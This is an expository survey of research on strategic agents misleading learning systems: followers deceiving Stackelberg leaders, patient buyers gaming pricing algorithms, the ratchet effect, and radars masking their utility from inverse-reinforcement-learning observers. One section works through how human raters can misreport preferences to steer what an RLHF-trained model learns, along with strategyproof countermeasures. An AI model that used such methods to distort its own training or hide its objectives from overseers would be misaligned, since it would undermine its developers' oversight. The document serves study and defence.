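In a security game, a defender spreads a limited number of guards over several targets, and an attacker sees how well the defender covers each one before choosing where to strike. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) showed that the attacker's best lie can leave the defender no better off than if it had learned nothing.

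In the paper's two-target example, the defender has one guard and loses 1 if an attack succeeds. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at target A and 1 at target B, and a failed attack is worth 0. If the attacker is honest, the defender guards A three-quarters of the time, which makes the two targets equally attractive. The attacker strikes A, and on average the attacker earns 0.75 and the defender loses 0.25. If the attacker acts as though A were worth only 1, the defender guards each target half the time. The attacker still strikes A, but the attacker's average gain rises to 1.5 and the defender's average loss to 0.5.

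An even split is the defender's maximin strategy, which gives it the best result it can guarantee whatever the attacker wants. The defender could have calculated this strategy without observing any attacks. Gan and colleagues prove that, in every security game of this kind, the attacker has an optimal lie that leads the defender to a maximin strategy.

No lie can make the defender accept less than its maximin payoff, because the defender could always fall back on its maximin strategy. This sets a minimum level of cover for whichever target the attacker strikes. The maximin strategy can keep every target at its minimum level simultaneously, so the attacker can strike its favourite target under the weakest cover any lie could obtain. If the maximin strategy gives every target some cover but none full cover, one optimal lie is to pretend that the game is zero-sum.

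The defender can again reply with a policy. In the example, it could commit to covering B one percentage point less than it would against an honest attacker. An attacker who claimed to value both targets equally would then have to strike B to act consistently with that claim, and would earn 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it could get by being honest.

To compare policies, Gan and colleagues divide the defender's payoff by what the defender would have earned against an honest attacker of the same type, and take the lowest ratio across types. The lowest payoff would be a poor measure because no policy can beat the maximin payoff against an attacker whose interests really are opposed to the defender's. For a finite list of types, they give an efficient algorithm that finds a policy that has the best ratio and makes honesty optimal for every type. The same problem is NP-hard for Stackelberg games in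 general.

They also offer a simpler policy for when the list of attacker types is infinite or unknown. The defender plays the strategy it has learned, but when the attacker appears indifferent between several targets, the defender randomises which one it tips the attacker towards, favouring those that are better for the defender. An honest attacker really is indifferent between these targets, so the randomness doesn't lower its payoff, but a lying attacker risks having to strike a target it doesn't want.

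In randomly generated games, a defender who ignored manipulation lost little unless the possible attacker types included the zero-sum type. When they did, all the other types had a reason to pose as it, and a defender who ignored manipulation did much worse than one with the optimal policy. The optimal policy sometimes recovered almost everything the defender would have earned from honest attackers. The simpler policy usually did better than ignoring manipulation but worse than the optimal policy.

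### Which outcomes a follower can induce

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a follower in a general Stackelberg game can pretend to have any payoffs, it can bring about exactly those outcomes that give the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower can find its favourite of these outcomes, and false payoffs that lead to it, in polynomial time.

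The leader would never settle for less than its maximin payoff, so the follower cannot induce an outcome that gives the leader less. To induce any other outcome, the follower threatens to answer every other commitment in a way that hurts the leader. Making these threats believable is the difficult part of the proof, because a real follower's responses all come from one fixed set of payoffs, and a leader could spot threats that no such payoffs would produce. Birmpas and colleagues show that false payoffs that produce the necessary threats always exist.

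In the game with U and D, the leader can guarantee itself 1 by playing D. The follower can therefore induce every outcome except U with R, and of these it prefers D with L. The leader still earns 2 there, so the follower's best lie does not always reduce the leader to its guaranteed minimum, although it does in security games.

The exact lie matters more if the leader can randomise. Suppose the follower claims to value R after U at 1, L after D at 1, and everything else at 0. The leader then plays U half the time, which is as often as it can while the follower still answers L. The leader earns 2.5 and the follower 2. The follower gets the full 3 by claiming to value R after U at 1 and everything else at 0. Any chance of U would then make it answer R, so the leader avoids U.

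Another of their examples shows how large the gain can be. The leader earns 1 if both play their first actions and 0 otherwise. The follower's second action is safe and always earns it 0.1, while its first earns it 1 if the leader plays its second action and 0 otherwise. An honest follower takes its first action as long as the leader plays its second at least 10% of the time. The leader therefore plays its second action exactly 10% of the time, so it earns 0.9 and the follower earns 0.1. If the follower pretends that its safe action is worth 0.99, the leader has to play its second action 99% of the time. The leader's payoff then falls to 0.01 and the follower's rises to 0.99. Lowering the true value of the safe action can make the gain as large a multiple of the honest payoff as one likes.

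The follower would do slightly better still by claiming 1, but the leader would then earn 0 whatever it did and might choose any strategy. Birmpas and colleagues prove that, unless the leader's own payoffs contain certain ties, the follower can get as close as it wants to the best inducible payoff while leaving the leader only one optimal choice. They do not work out the leader's best policy, which they expect to be very hard to compute when the follower can pretend to have any payoffs.

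*Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) extended these results to games in which the two sides take turns. In one example, a false payoff function raises the follower's true payoff from 3 to 4. If the leader cannot randomise, the maximin condition again determines which outcomes the follower can induce. If the leader can randomise, the condition is no longer enough, because the follower's responses have to look sensible at every later point in the game. The follower can still find its best lie efficiently.

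Randomising can help a leader against an honest follower, and in another of Chen and colleagues' examples it raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 2.8. But they also show that randomising does not protect the leader from manipulation, since the best lie earns the follower at least as much when the leader can randomise as when the leader cannot.

### Steering a leader who learns from its own rewards

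A leader can also learn without estimating the follower's payoffs, by using a no-regret algorithm. Such an algorithm tracks only the rewards from the leader's own actions, and over time does about as well on average as the best single action would have. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, Yu and Chen (2024) showed that a follower can steer this kind of leader too.

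The method starts from the follower's favourite combination of actions. The follower plans to play its part of that combination if the leader plays the leader's part, and to answer any other action with the response that is worst for the leader. If the leader would still prefer another action, the follower drops the combination and tries its next favourite. In the game with U and D, the follower starts with D and L, so it plans to answer D with L and U with R. The leader gets 2 from D and 0 from U, so the first plan works.

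The follower needs to know the leader's rewards to make this plan. If it sees noisy samples of both sides' rewards, it can learn those rewards as it plays. Yu and Chen prove that, against one of the learning algorithms they study, the number of rounds in which the follower fails to play its best manipulation grows only logarithmically with the length of the game. In simulations with five actions per side and rewards between 0 and 1, manipulation raised the follower's average reward by about 0.22 when it knew all the rewards in advance, and by about 0.3 in a separate experiment where it had to learn them.

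A leader can also manipulate a follower who learns. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a leader who first makes one of the follower's actions highly rewarding, then exploits the follower's resulting high estimate of that action.

### Learning from a follower who plans ahead

Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* that learning is usually still worthwhile for a leader, even though followers can easily manipulate it. In their model, the follower knows the leader's whole policy and cares about future rounds as much as the leader does. The leader knows how common each type of follower is and commits in advance to how it will react to every sequence of responses.

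Suppose the leader's best fixed strategy makes some group of types respond in ways that no other type does, and the leader would prefer a different strategy against that group. The leader can play the fixed strategy until the last round, then switch to the preferred one if the follower has always responded like a member of the group. An outsider who poses as a member, or a member who poses as an outsider, loses in every earlier round and can gain only in the last, so no follower has a reason to pose if the game is long enough. The leader could also switch earlier, as long as the losses from posing before the switch still outweigh the gains after it.

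The leader has to promise to wait before using what it learns, because followers would otherwise hide their type from the start. Albert and colleagues prove that in games with random follower payoffs, the probability that a suitable group exists approaches 1 as the number of types grows, as long as no single action is always best for the leader. A seller setting a price for one buyer is an exception, because at the seller's best price some type of buyer is indifferent between buying and refusing, so that type loses nothing by posing as another.

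A leader can also reward a follower for behaviour that reveals its type. In one two-round example with two equally likely follower types, the best fixed strategy earns the leader an average of 5.17 per round. A better policy starts with an action the leader likes, then offers better terms in the second round to a follower who responds as the leader wants. One type accepts a worse result in the first round to get those terms, while the other would lose more in the first round than it would gain in the second. This policy raises the leader's average to 5.38. A leader who knew the follower's type from the start but had to use a fixed strategy against each type would still average 5.17.

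Finding the best such policy is NP-hard. In simulations, a heuristic that learns for the first few rounds and then exploits what it has learned came close to the best policy, and it runs in polynomial time if the number of learning rounds is fixed. Albert and colleagues stress that their result concerns the leader's average payoff over a known mix of types. In earlier work by Balseiro and colleagues, a leader maximizing its worst-case payoff gained nothing from learning.

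*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) measures how the leader's loss depends on how much the follower can manipulate. In a simple version of the paper's game, the leader and follower contribute towards a target that only the follower knows. Both lose the square of any shortfall. The follower also loses the square of its own contribution, and the leader also loses the square of the follower's contribution plus twice the square of its own.

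Suppose the target is 1. The leader contributes a fifth of its estimate, so if the estimate is right, the leader contributes 0.2 and the follower contributes 0.4. The follower would prefer the leader to believe the target was 5, because the leader would then contribute the full 1 by itself. But the follower can make the target seem larger only by contributing more than it would like. If the leader assumes the follower is not exaggerating, the follower's best constant exaggeration is to act as if the target were about 1.15. This lowers the follower's cost by only about 4%, so a follower can have a reason to manipulate the leader and still gain little from it.

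In the general game, Güçlü and colleagues give the follower a manipulation budget, which limits the expected sum of its squared deviations from its honest responses. They define the leader's loss as the amount by which its total cost exceeds what it would have been had the leader known the target from the start. If the follower is honest, this loss need only grow logarithmically with the number of rounds. With a larger manipulation budget, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the budget, until it is proportional to the number of rounds. No learning rule of the kind they consider can make the worst-case loss grow more slowly, and a simple rule achieves this rate.

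The proof shows why more accurate learning doesn't solve the problem. Even if the leader could reliably tell two similar types apart, one could copy the other's responses exactly, so the leader would observe the same thing from both. To do this, the imitator would deviate from its own honest response by as much as the other type deviates from its own, plus a constant that offsets the difference between the types. The more accurately the leader responds to each type, the more the follower gains from this imitation.

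They also found a case in which a little manipulation helps the leader. If the learning rule is biased, the follower's exaggeration can partly cancel the bias, so the leader's loss first falls and then rises as the manipulation budget grows.

### What a follower needs to find the manipulation

These theorems show that followers often have a reason to mislead a learning leader, and they put limits on what followers can gain by doing so. They don't show that any real follower would discover how to do it. Most assume that the follower already knows the leader's payoffs and how the leader will use what it learns. In Birmpas and colleagues' model, for example, the follower needs the leader's payoffs to work out which outcomes the leader will accept.

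Yu and Chen argue that a follower who sees only its own rewards cannot manipulate the leader and should simply give its best response each round. That may be too strong, because such a follower could notice that the leader plays U less often after it answers R, and learn the lie by trial and error. But it would take an immediate loss, and would benefit only if it kept answering R long enough for the leader's behaviour to change. The theorems do not cover how likely a follower is to persist.

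Several of the results also ignore what the follower loses by lying while the leader learns. The two 2019 papers and Birmpas and colleagues treat learning as a single step in which the follower reports its payoffs, which is reasonable if the leader learns quickly and then uses the result for a long time. If the leader in the first example tried U ten times before settling, the follower would give up 10 units before it began to benefit from the lie.

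A leader can settle on the wrong strategy even when the follower isn't trying to deceive it. Yu and Chen prove that when both sides use a standard learning algorithm, a follower who is honestly looking for its best response can cause the leader to abandon its best action permanently. The follower's early mistakes make that action look bad, and the leader may then try it too rarely to discover that it is good. A leader who settles on D after seeing R in response to U may therefore have faced either a manipulative follower or one that was still learning.

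## Theorems on sellers and systems that learn from choices and feedback

Albert and colleagues' method for learning from a far-sighted follower fails when a seller sets a price for a single buyer. Theorists have studied this case separately, partly because many auctions for online advertising space attract only one bidder, so the seller's minimum price determines its revenue.

Suppose a buyer values a good at 1 and can buy one in each of two rounds. The seller asks 0.8 in the first round, then lowers the price to 0.4 if the buyer refuses and keeps it at 0.8 otherwise. Let δ be the weight the buyer gives the second round relative to the first. The buyer gains 0.2 + 0.2δ by buying twice and 0.6δ by refusing and then buying, so refusing is better if δ is above 0.5. If the game never ends and each round counts δ times as much as the one before, refusing in the first round is better if δ is above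 one third.

The buyer gives up 0.2 now to get a lower price later, so this lie benefits only a patient buyer. The seller cannot tell that buyer's refusal from the refusal of an honest buyer who values the good at 0.5.

### Learning prices from a patient buyer

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) show why an ordinary no-regret algorithm doesn't protect the seller. A buyer who accepts only very low prices teaches the algorithm to charge them. The algorithm still meets its guarantee, because no other fixed price would have earned more from a buyer who refused anything higher. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, the gap between the seller's revenue and what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

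Their simplest pricing rule starts at 1, cuts the price by a fixed proportion after each refusal, and leaves the price unchanged after a purchase. Over 10,000 rounds, the recommended cut is about 1%. An honest buyer who values the good at 0.5 ends up paying just under 0.50. A strategic buyer with the same value who weights each round 0.9 times as much as the one before refuses until the price falls to about 0.46. If the factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the buyer refuses until the price falls to about 0.25.

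The regret of this rule grows at most in proportion to T_γ√T, where T is the number of rounds and T_γ is the sum of the weights the buyer gives them. T_γ is about 10 for the buyer with a weight of 0.9 and 100 for the more patient one. Amin and colleagues also give a rule for buyers whose value changes randomly from round to round. This rule alternates between testing every price and charging the one that earned the most. The tests last longer than accuracy requires because a buyer who lies during a test misses good purchases, and misses more of them when the test is longer.

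Amin and colleagues prove that, for every pricing rule, some buyer causes the seller regret of at least T_γ/12. If the buyer cares about all rounds equally, T_γ equals T, the number of rounds, so the seller loses a fixed share of its potential revenue no matter how long it learns.

The proof treats the whole repeated game as a single sale. A buyer with one value can copy the responses of a buyer with another, so the seller's rule is in effect a menu from which each buyer picks its favourite item. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, no menu earns more than 1/4 per round on average, which the seller can get by charging 1/2 every round. A seller who knew each buyer's value would average 1/2 per round. The seller can still learn the value, for example by setting prices at random, since the buyer then has no reason to lie. But it cannot profit from that knowledge, because the buyer would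 lie if the seller planned to use it.

### Making a false refusal expensive

Advertisers often want to reach people soon after they visit a website or before a film opens, while the seller can wait for its money. Later algorithms exploit this difference in patience. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) begins with binary search, which finds an honest buyer's value quickly but lets a buyer push the price below half its value with a single lie. If the seller instead only lowers the price until the buyer accepts, regret can grow as fast as √T even with honest buyers, because small cuts take many rounds and large cuts can take the price well below the buyer's value.

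In Mohri and Muñoz Medina's solution, the seller searches quickly but repeats each refused price several times before lowering it. In the opening example, suppose the seller asks 0.8 for r rounds before dropping to 0.4 for good. If the game never ends, the buyer gains from lying only if δ^r is above one third. A buyer with δ = 0.9 therefore stops lying if the seller asks 0.8 at least 11 times, but one with δ = 0.99 stops only if the seller asks it at least 110 times. When the seller meets an honest buyer who values the good at 0.5, it loses revenue because it makes no sales during the repetitions.

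*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) reviews the resulting improvements and adds another rule. The table assumes that the buyer's value and impatience are fixed. The last column gives the growth term for a million rounds without constants, which can be large for a patient buyer.

| Pricing rule | Regret grows at most like | Growth term at T = 1,000,000 |
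|---|---|---|
| Cut the price after each refusal | √T | 1,000 |
| Search quickly, repeating refused prices | log T × log log T | 36 |
| Repeat refused prices, but sometimes return to higher ones (PRRFES) | log log T | 2.6 |
| Never lower the price (Drutsa) | log log T | 2.6 |

The last two rules match the best possible growth rate against an honest buyer, and the seller can use them without knowing how many rounds there will be. Drutsa reports that when the number of rounds is unknown, rules that treat each refusal as proof that the buyer's value is lower have regret proportional to T, even if they repeat refused prices. PRRFES never charges less than a price the buyer has accepted, but it may later charge more than a price the buyer refused, since refusals are the responses a buyer has a reason to fake.

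### Promising not to use purchase history

If buyers are as patient as the seller, the seller may do best to ignore what it learns. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) studies a seller that can recognise returning customers and commits to its prices in advance. Each customer may buy once in each of two periods. Suppose half value the good at 10 and half at 4. If the seller charges everyone 10, only half the customers buy, and it earns an average of 10 per customer over the two periods. If it charges everyone 4, they all buy, and it earns 8 per customer.

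If customers never think ahead, the seller can do better by starting at 10 and offering 4 in the second period to anyone who refused. High-value customers pay 20 in total and low-value customers pay 4, an average of 12 per customer. But a far-sighted high-value customer would refuse at first and then buy at 4, for a gain of 6. To get far-sighted high-value customers to buy in both periods, the seller can charge them at most 14 in total, which lowers the average to 9.

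That 9 is halfway between the two flat-price results, 10 and 8. Acquisti and Varian prove that this always happens in their model, so using purchase history never beats the better flat price when all customers are far-sighted. In a mixed population, it does better only if enough customers are short-sighted, which in this example means more than three quarters.

The seller can also give customers a reason to be recognised, such as faster checkout or better recommendations. If the second purchase is worth more than the first to high-value customers, but not to low-value ones, using purchase history can become profitable even when everyone thinks ahead.

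A seller who cannot commit does much worse. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, analyse a long relationship in which trade gradually reveals the buyer's value. Suppose the value is either 1 or 0.4 and ten equally important rounds remain. A high-value buyer who reveals its value will face a price of 1 in every later round. By passing as a low-value buyer, it can gain 0.6 in each of the nine later rounds, or 5.4 in total. The seller would have to pay it at least 4.4 to take the good now and reveal its value, and a low-value buyer would accept that offer too. The seller therefore charges 0.4 until near the end.

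*Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) compares what a seller earns under different degrees of commitment to future prices, when the buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Over n rounds, a seller with full commitment earns n/4, while the earnings of a seller with no commitment don't grow with n. A seller who can promise only not to raise the price after a purchase, as in a fixed-term phone contract, can earn roughly √(n/2). Over 200 rounds, that is about 10, compared with 50 under full commitment.

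Lecture notes by Liang on Hart and Tirole's model show that, if buyers are anonymous, a seller of goods used up each period earns as much without committing to future prices as with commitment. High-value buyers then have no reason to hide their valuations, because the seller, like the café owner who cannot tell customers apart, cannot use a buyer's past purchases to charge that buyer more.

A buyer's refusal can also be an honest signal of low value. In the two-period model in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006), a high-value buyer may refuse a high price to pass as a low-value one. But a low-value buyer may also refuse a price it would otherwise accept, to prove that its value really is low. The seller often does best to set a price that reveals nothing about the buyer's value.

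### The ratchet effect

Economists first noticed this problem in planned economies, where a factory that exceeded its target could expect a higher target the following year. Managers therefore held back production, a response known as the ratchet effect. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a firm that is either productive or unproductive and a planner who cannot commit to next year's terms.

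In a simple numerical version, making y units costs an unproductive firm y²/2 and a productive one y²/4. The planner pays a bonus of 1 per unit and subtracts a fixed charge that leaves an unproductive firm with no profit. An unproductive firm makes 1 unit. A productive firm maximizes this year's profit by making 2, and earns 0.25 less if it makes only 1. But if the planner learns that the firm is productive, it will raise the fixed charge next year and take all the profit. A productive firm that has hidden its type by making 1 unit will earn 0.5 next year. The firm therefore does better by hiding if it values next year's profit more than half as much as this year's.

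At somewhat lower weights, productive firms reveal themselves only some of the time. If they always did, the planner would take low output as proof of low productivity and offer a higher bonus the following year, which would make hiding worthwhile again. At still lower weights, they always reveal themselves.

The planner can discourage hiding, and so get more information, by paying a larger bonus in the first year. Doubling that bonus quadruples the first-year cost of hiding. Freixas and colleagues prove that, if hiding costs more as the bonus rises and the planner wants both types to produce, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as it would be in a one-year relationship.

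Separating types becomes harder when they are close together. If the productive firm is only 10% more productive than the other, hiding costs it about 0.005 this year and gains it 0.05 next year, so it hides unless it gives next year almost no weight. The cost shrinks with the square of the difference between types, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to it. This helps explain Laffont and Tirole's (1988) result that a regulator without commitment cannot design a first-period scheme that fully separates a continuous range of types.

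In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri study an employer and a worker who may interact indefinitely. As both become extremely patient, only two outcomes remain. If the worker is unlikely to be productive, the employer offers the same contract to productive and unproductive workers and never learns which type the worker is. If the worker is likely to be productive, the employer offers terms that drive out unproductive workers at the start.

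### How a rater can gain by misreporting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains systems such as chatbots on people's judgements. Raters compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward function to the raters' choices, usually with the softmax rule for two options. The developers then train the system to produce outputs that score well on this function. The raters are the observed agents, and the system is the observer.

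A rater who lies loses nothing at the time, unlike a buyer, who has to give up a purchase, because choosing the worse output takes no more effort than choosing the better one. Patience therefore matters less for raters, who are limited by how the system combines the answers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two policies. Policy A has 0.5 of each of two features, say humour and detail, while policy B has 0.75 of humour and no detail. The first rater cares only about humour and the second only about detail. The total value to the raters is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system learns A if both raters are honest.

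The first rater can instead answer as if they disliked detail as much as they liked humour. The reported value of A falls to 0.5, so the system learns B. The first rater's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

A single rater can do much more damage than this. In one example with 11 raters, ten each care about humour with a strength of 0.1, and the last cares about detail with a strength of 1. Policy A has 0.99 of humour and nothing else, while B has 0.1 of detail and 0.995 of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the last rater claims to care only about the third feature, with a strength of 1, B's reported value is 0.995 against A's 0.99, so B is chosen. The group's true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1, while the liar gains 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to show that one strategic rater can make an existing RLHF method almost arbitrarily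 bad. The construction requires one rater whose reported preferences can be as strong as everyone else's combined.

Standard RLHF, which pools all comparisons without tracking who made them, has a related weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose two raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and a third ranks them B, C, A. A and B tie with four wins each. If one of the first two raters falsely reports preferring C to B, B drops to three wins and A wins the vote.

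### The price of a rule that nobody can game

An RLHF method is strategyproof if reporting honestly is each rater's best strategy, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can produce a policy only 1/k as good for the group as the best policy.

The proof turns the learning problem into an election in which raters vote on policies. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible winners must always pick the favorite of one fixed voter. Suppose this voter is one of ten raters and slightly prefers policy A to policy B, while the other nine love B and get nothing from A. The rule picks A, which is worth 1 in total, although B is worth almost 10.

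Picking a rater at random and following their preference doesn't help in the worst case. If ten raters each have a different favourite but share a close second choice, the random rule picks one rater's favourite, worth about 1 in total, over the shared choice, worth almost 10. A better rule would have to use the raters' second choices and the strength of their preferences, which would give them a reason to misreport both.

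Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that a policy can set each feature independently, so that more humour never requires less detail. The policies in the two-rater example don't satisfy this. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in four steps:

1. It estimates each rater's weight on every feature from that rater's comparisons.
2. It works out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
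3. It takes the median across raters, feature by feature, for every plausible combination of weights.
4. It picks the policy whose worst value across those medians is highest.

Using the median discourages exaggeration. Suppose three raters give humour weights of −0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. The average is slightly negative, so a system using averages would minimise humour. The third rater could reverse this by claiming a weight of 1. The median is −0.3, and no claim by the third rater can raise it. If the system knew each reported weight exactly, honest reporting would always be optimal.

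In practice, the system has to estimate the weights, and estimation errors can make some lies profitable. The most a rater can gain is proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the possible policies. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also cover every policy that a lie might bring about, whereas ordinary guarantees for RLHF require good coverage only of the best policy.

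The method's loss in quality has two parts. The first shrinks like √(d/k) as the number of raters, k, grows. The second grows like k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so with ten times as many raters, each may need to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep this part from growing.

The first part depends on the median approaching the average as more raters join. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that this happens for a broad class of distributions, but it fails when preferences are skewed. If two thirds of raters give humour a weight of −0.1 and one third give it a weight of 1, the median of a large group stays near −0.1, while the average is about 0.27. The method would then minimise humour although the group as a whole would benefit from more of it. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, but the system needs that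 information in this case.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also traces manipulation to strength of preference. In RLHF, a rater who picks one output 90% of the time appears to care more than one who picks it 60% of the time, so raters can exaggerate or understate their preferences by changing how consistently they choose. In the limit where raters always choose the same way, they can misreport only which output they prefer. RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote, and the difference shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive.

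Payments are another solution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. In the two-rater example, the first rater's lie lowers the second rater's payoff by 0.5. If the first rater had to pay that amount, lying would earn 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, less than the 0.5 from honesty. The system could then use the strength of everyone's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications.

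### What buyers and raters need to know

A seller needs some idea of the buyer's patience to decide how often to repeat a refused price, and the buyer needs to know the seller's pricing rule. The pricing results, like the theorems on leaders and followers, therefore provide little evidence about how often real buyers would lie.

A rater needs to know even more. In the two-rater example, lying helps the first rater only because of the second rater's particular preferences and the policies available. With other preferences, the same lie could change nothing or lead to a policy the liar likes less. Kleine Buening and colleagues' work is entirely theoretical, and it assumes that raters care about what the trained system will do. A rater paid by the task may care more about finishing quickly and give careless answers that are not meant to favor any particular policy.

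## Algorithms built to mislead a preference-inference method

The theorems about buyers and raters establish when lying would benefit them. Engineers have instead assumed that an agent wants to hide its preferences, written algorithms that hide them from a particular inference method, and measured how much worse off this leaves the agent. Several of these algorithms target the revealed-preference test, a method from economics.

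### Testing whether any utility function fits

Economists use revealed-preference tests to check whether any utility function could explain a set of choices. Suppose a shopper has $4 to spend each week on two goods, which cost $1 and $2 in week 1 and $2 and $1 in week 2. A shopper who buys only four units of the first good in week 1 and only four units of the second in week 2 passes the test. Each purchase would have cost $8 in the other week, so the shopper never chose one when the other was also affordable.

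A shopper who buys (0, 2) and then (2, 0) fails. In week 1, (2, 0) would have cost only 2, leaving money for more, so this shopper must prefer (0, 2). The choice in week 2 implies the opposite preference for the same reason. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can explain both choices.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out Afriat's theorem, which covers any number of choices. According to the theorem, some utility function explains all the choices exactly when they contain no contradiction of this kind, including longer loops in which the shopper picks A over B, B over C and C over A. An observer can check this by looking for numbers that satisfy one inequality for every pair of choices j and k:

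U(j) ≤ U(k) + λ(k) × (cost of j at k's prices − cost of k at k's prices)

Here U(k) is the utility of bundle k, and λ(k) is the value to the shopper of an extra unit of money when choosing that bundle. If any values of U and λ fit the shopper's choices, many others do too, so the observer gets a set of candidate utility functions rather than a single estimate.

A candidate's margin measures how far it is from violating these inequalities. Suppose a shopper's true utility is √x + √y for amounts x and y of two goods. The best bundles are (2.67, 0.67) in week 1 and (0.67, 2.67) in week 2. Each gives a utility of 2.45, and an extra unit of money would add about 0.31. In week 1 the second bundle would have cost 6, which is 2 over budget, so the inequality caps its utility at 2.45 + 2 × 0.31 = 3.06. Its actual utility is 2.45, so the margin is 0.61.

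### Moving the true utility to the edge

A cognitive radar adapts its signals to the target it tracks. A hostile drone can vary its manoeuvres, which act like prices, and observe how the radar divides its measuring effort. If the drone's operators learn what the radar maximises, they can jam it more effectively. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?*, proposed that the radar change its responses slightly so that its true utility only just passes the observer's test.

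They later put the problem in this form:

minimise Σ [u(best response) − u(actual response)]
subject to new margin ≤ (1 − η) × original margin

The masking parameter η runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the radar responds normally, and at 1 the margin of its true utility is zero.

If we keep the value of money at 0.31, the shopper can halve both gaps with the least loss of utility by buying (2, 1) and then (1, 2). Each bundle would have cost 5 in the other week instead of 6, and the shopper's utility falls by only 1.4%. To remove the margin, the shopper buys 1.33 of each good in both weeks and loses 5.7% of the utility. The choice then no longer depends on the prices, so the observer learns nothing from changing them.

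The shopper's identical bundles still pass the test, although Pattanayak and colleagues sometimes describe complete masking as making the radar look as if it maximised nothing. For example, these bundles are the best choices for somebody whose utility is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. The observer can still conclude that the shopper maximises something, but has less reason to single out the true utility.

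Even this depends on how the observer chooses among candidate utilities. Pattanayak and colleagues assume that a large margin makes the observer confident in a candidate. But Afriat's theorem does not rank the candidates that pass, so an observer who gave them all equal weight would still be considering the true utility.

How much an agent must change its responses to mask its utility function depends on that function. In the 50-round simulations in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), a radar with a quadratic utility had to change its responses only about a tenth as much as one with a square-root utility for the same η.

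### An observer with noisy measurements

An observer that measures the responses imprecisely cannot reject a utility function over a tiny violation. It can use a statistical test that allows for measurement error and wrongly rejects a utility maximiser at most, say, 5% of the time. In *Meta-Cognition* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), the radar balances its loss of utility against the probability that its true utility fails such a test. The simulation lasted 20 rounds, and each response had three components.

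| Weight on masking | True utility fails (5% test) | Radar's loss (5% test) | True utility fails (20% test) | Radar's loss (20% test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 | 36% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 | 61% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 | 79% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 | 83% | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |

The radar in this simulation can earn a utility of about 1.2 per round, so a loss of 0.043 is small. With the 5% test, the loss decreases from the second-to-last row to the last even though the weight increases, probably because the search method finds only locally best responses.

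The failure rates overstate how often the radar would fool the observer. They measure the probability that the radar's true utility fits the noisy data badly, but the observer's test accepts the radar as a maximiser if any utility function fits. A radar that gave the same response in every round would reach a 100% failure rate on this measure, but the observer's test would usually accept it.

### Hiding a limit when the utility is known

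Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) use the term *inverse-inverse reinforcement learning* for misleading an observer who uses IRL. Their paper of that name studies an agent that hides a constraint rather than its utility. The observer sets the agent's utility function in each round, so it already knows what the agent wants and is trying to infer the limits on what the agent can do.

The observer's reasoning resembles the shopper test in reverse. If another response would have scored higher than the one the agent chose, the agent must have been unable to afford it. Let g(b) be the cost of response b and γₖ the agent's spending limit in round k. For each pair of rounds, the true cost function passes the test with a gap of

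g(bⱼ) − g(bₖ) − λₖ × [uₖ(bⱼ) − uₖ(bₖ)]

where λₖ converts utility into cost. The margin ψ is the smallest of these gaps. The agent replaces its true limits with false ones, γ̃ₖ, and gives its best response to each false limit. It chooses the false limits by solving

minimise Σ (γ̃ₖ − γₖ)²
subject to ψ(false limits) ≤ (1 − η) × ψ(true limits)

With η = 0.8, for example, the agent makes the smallest changes to its limits that cut the margin to a fifth of its original size. Raising η never allows smaller changes, because the target is stricter.

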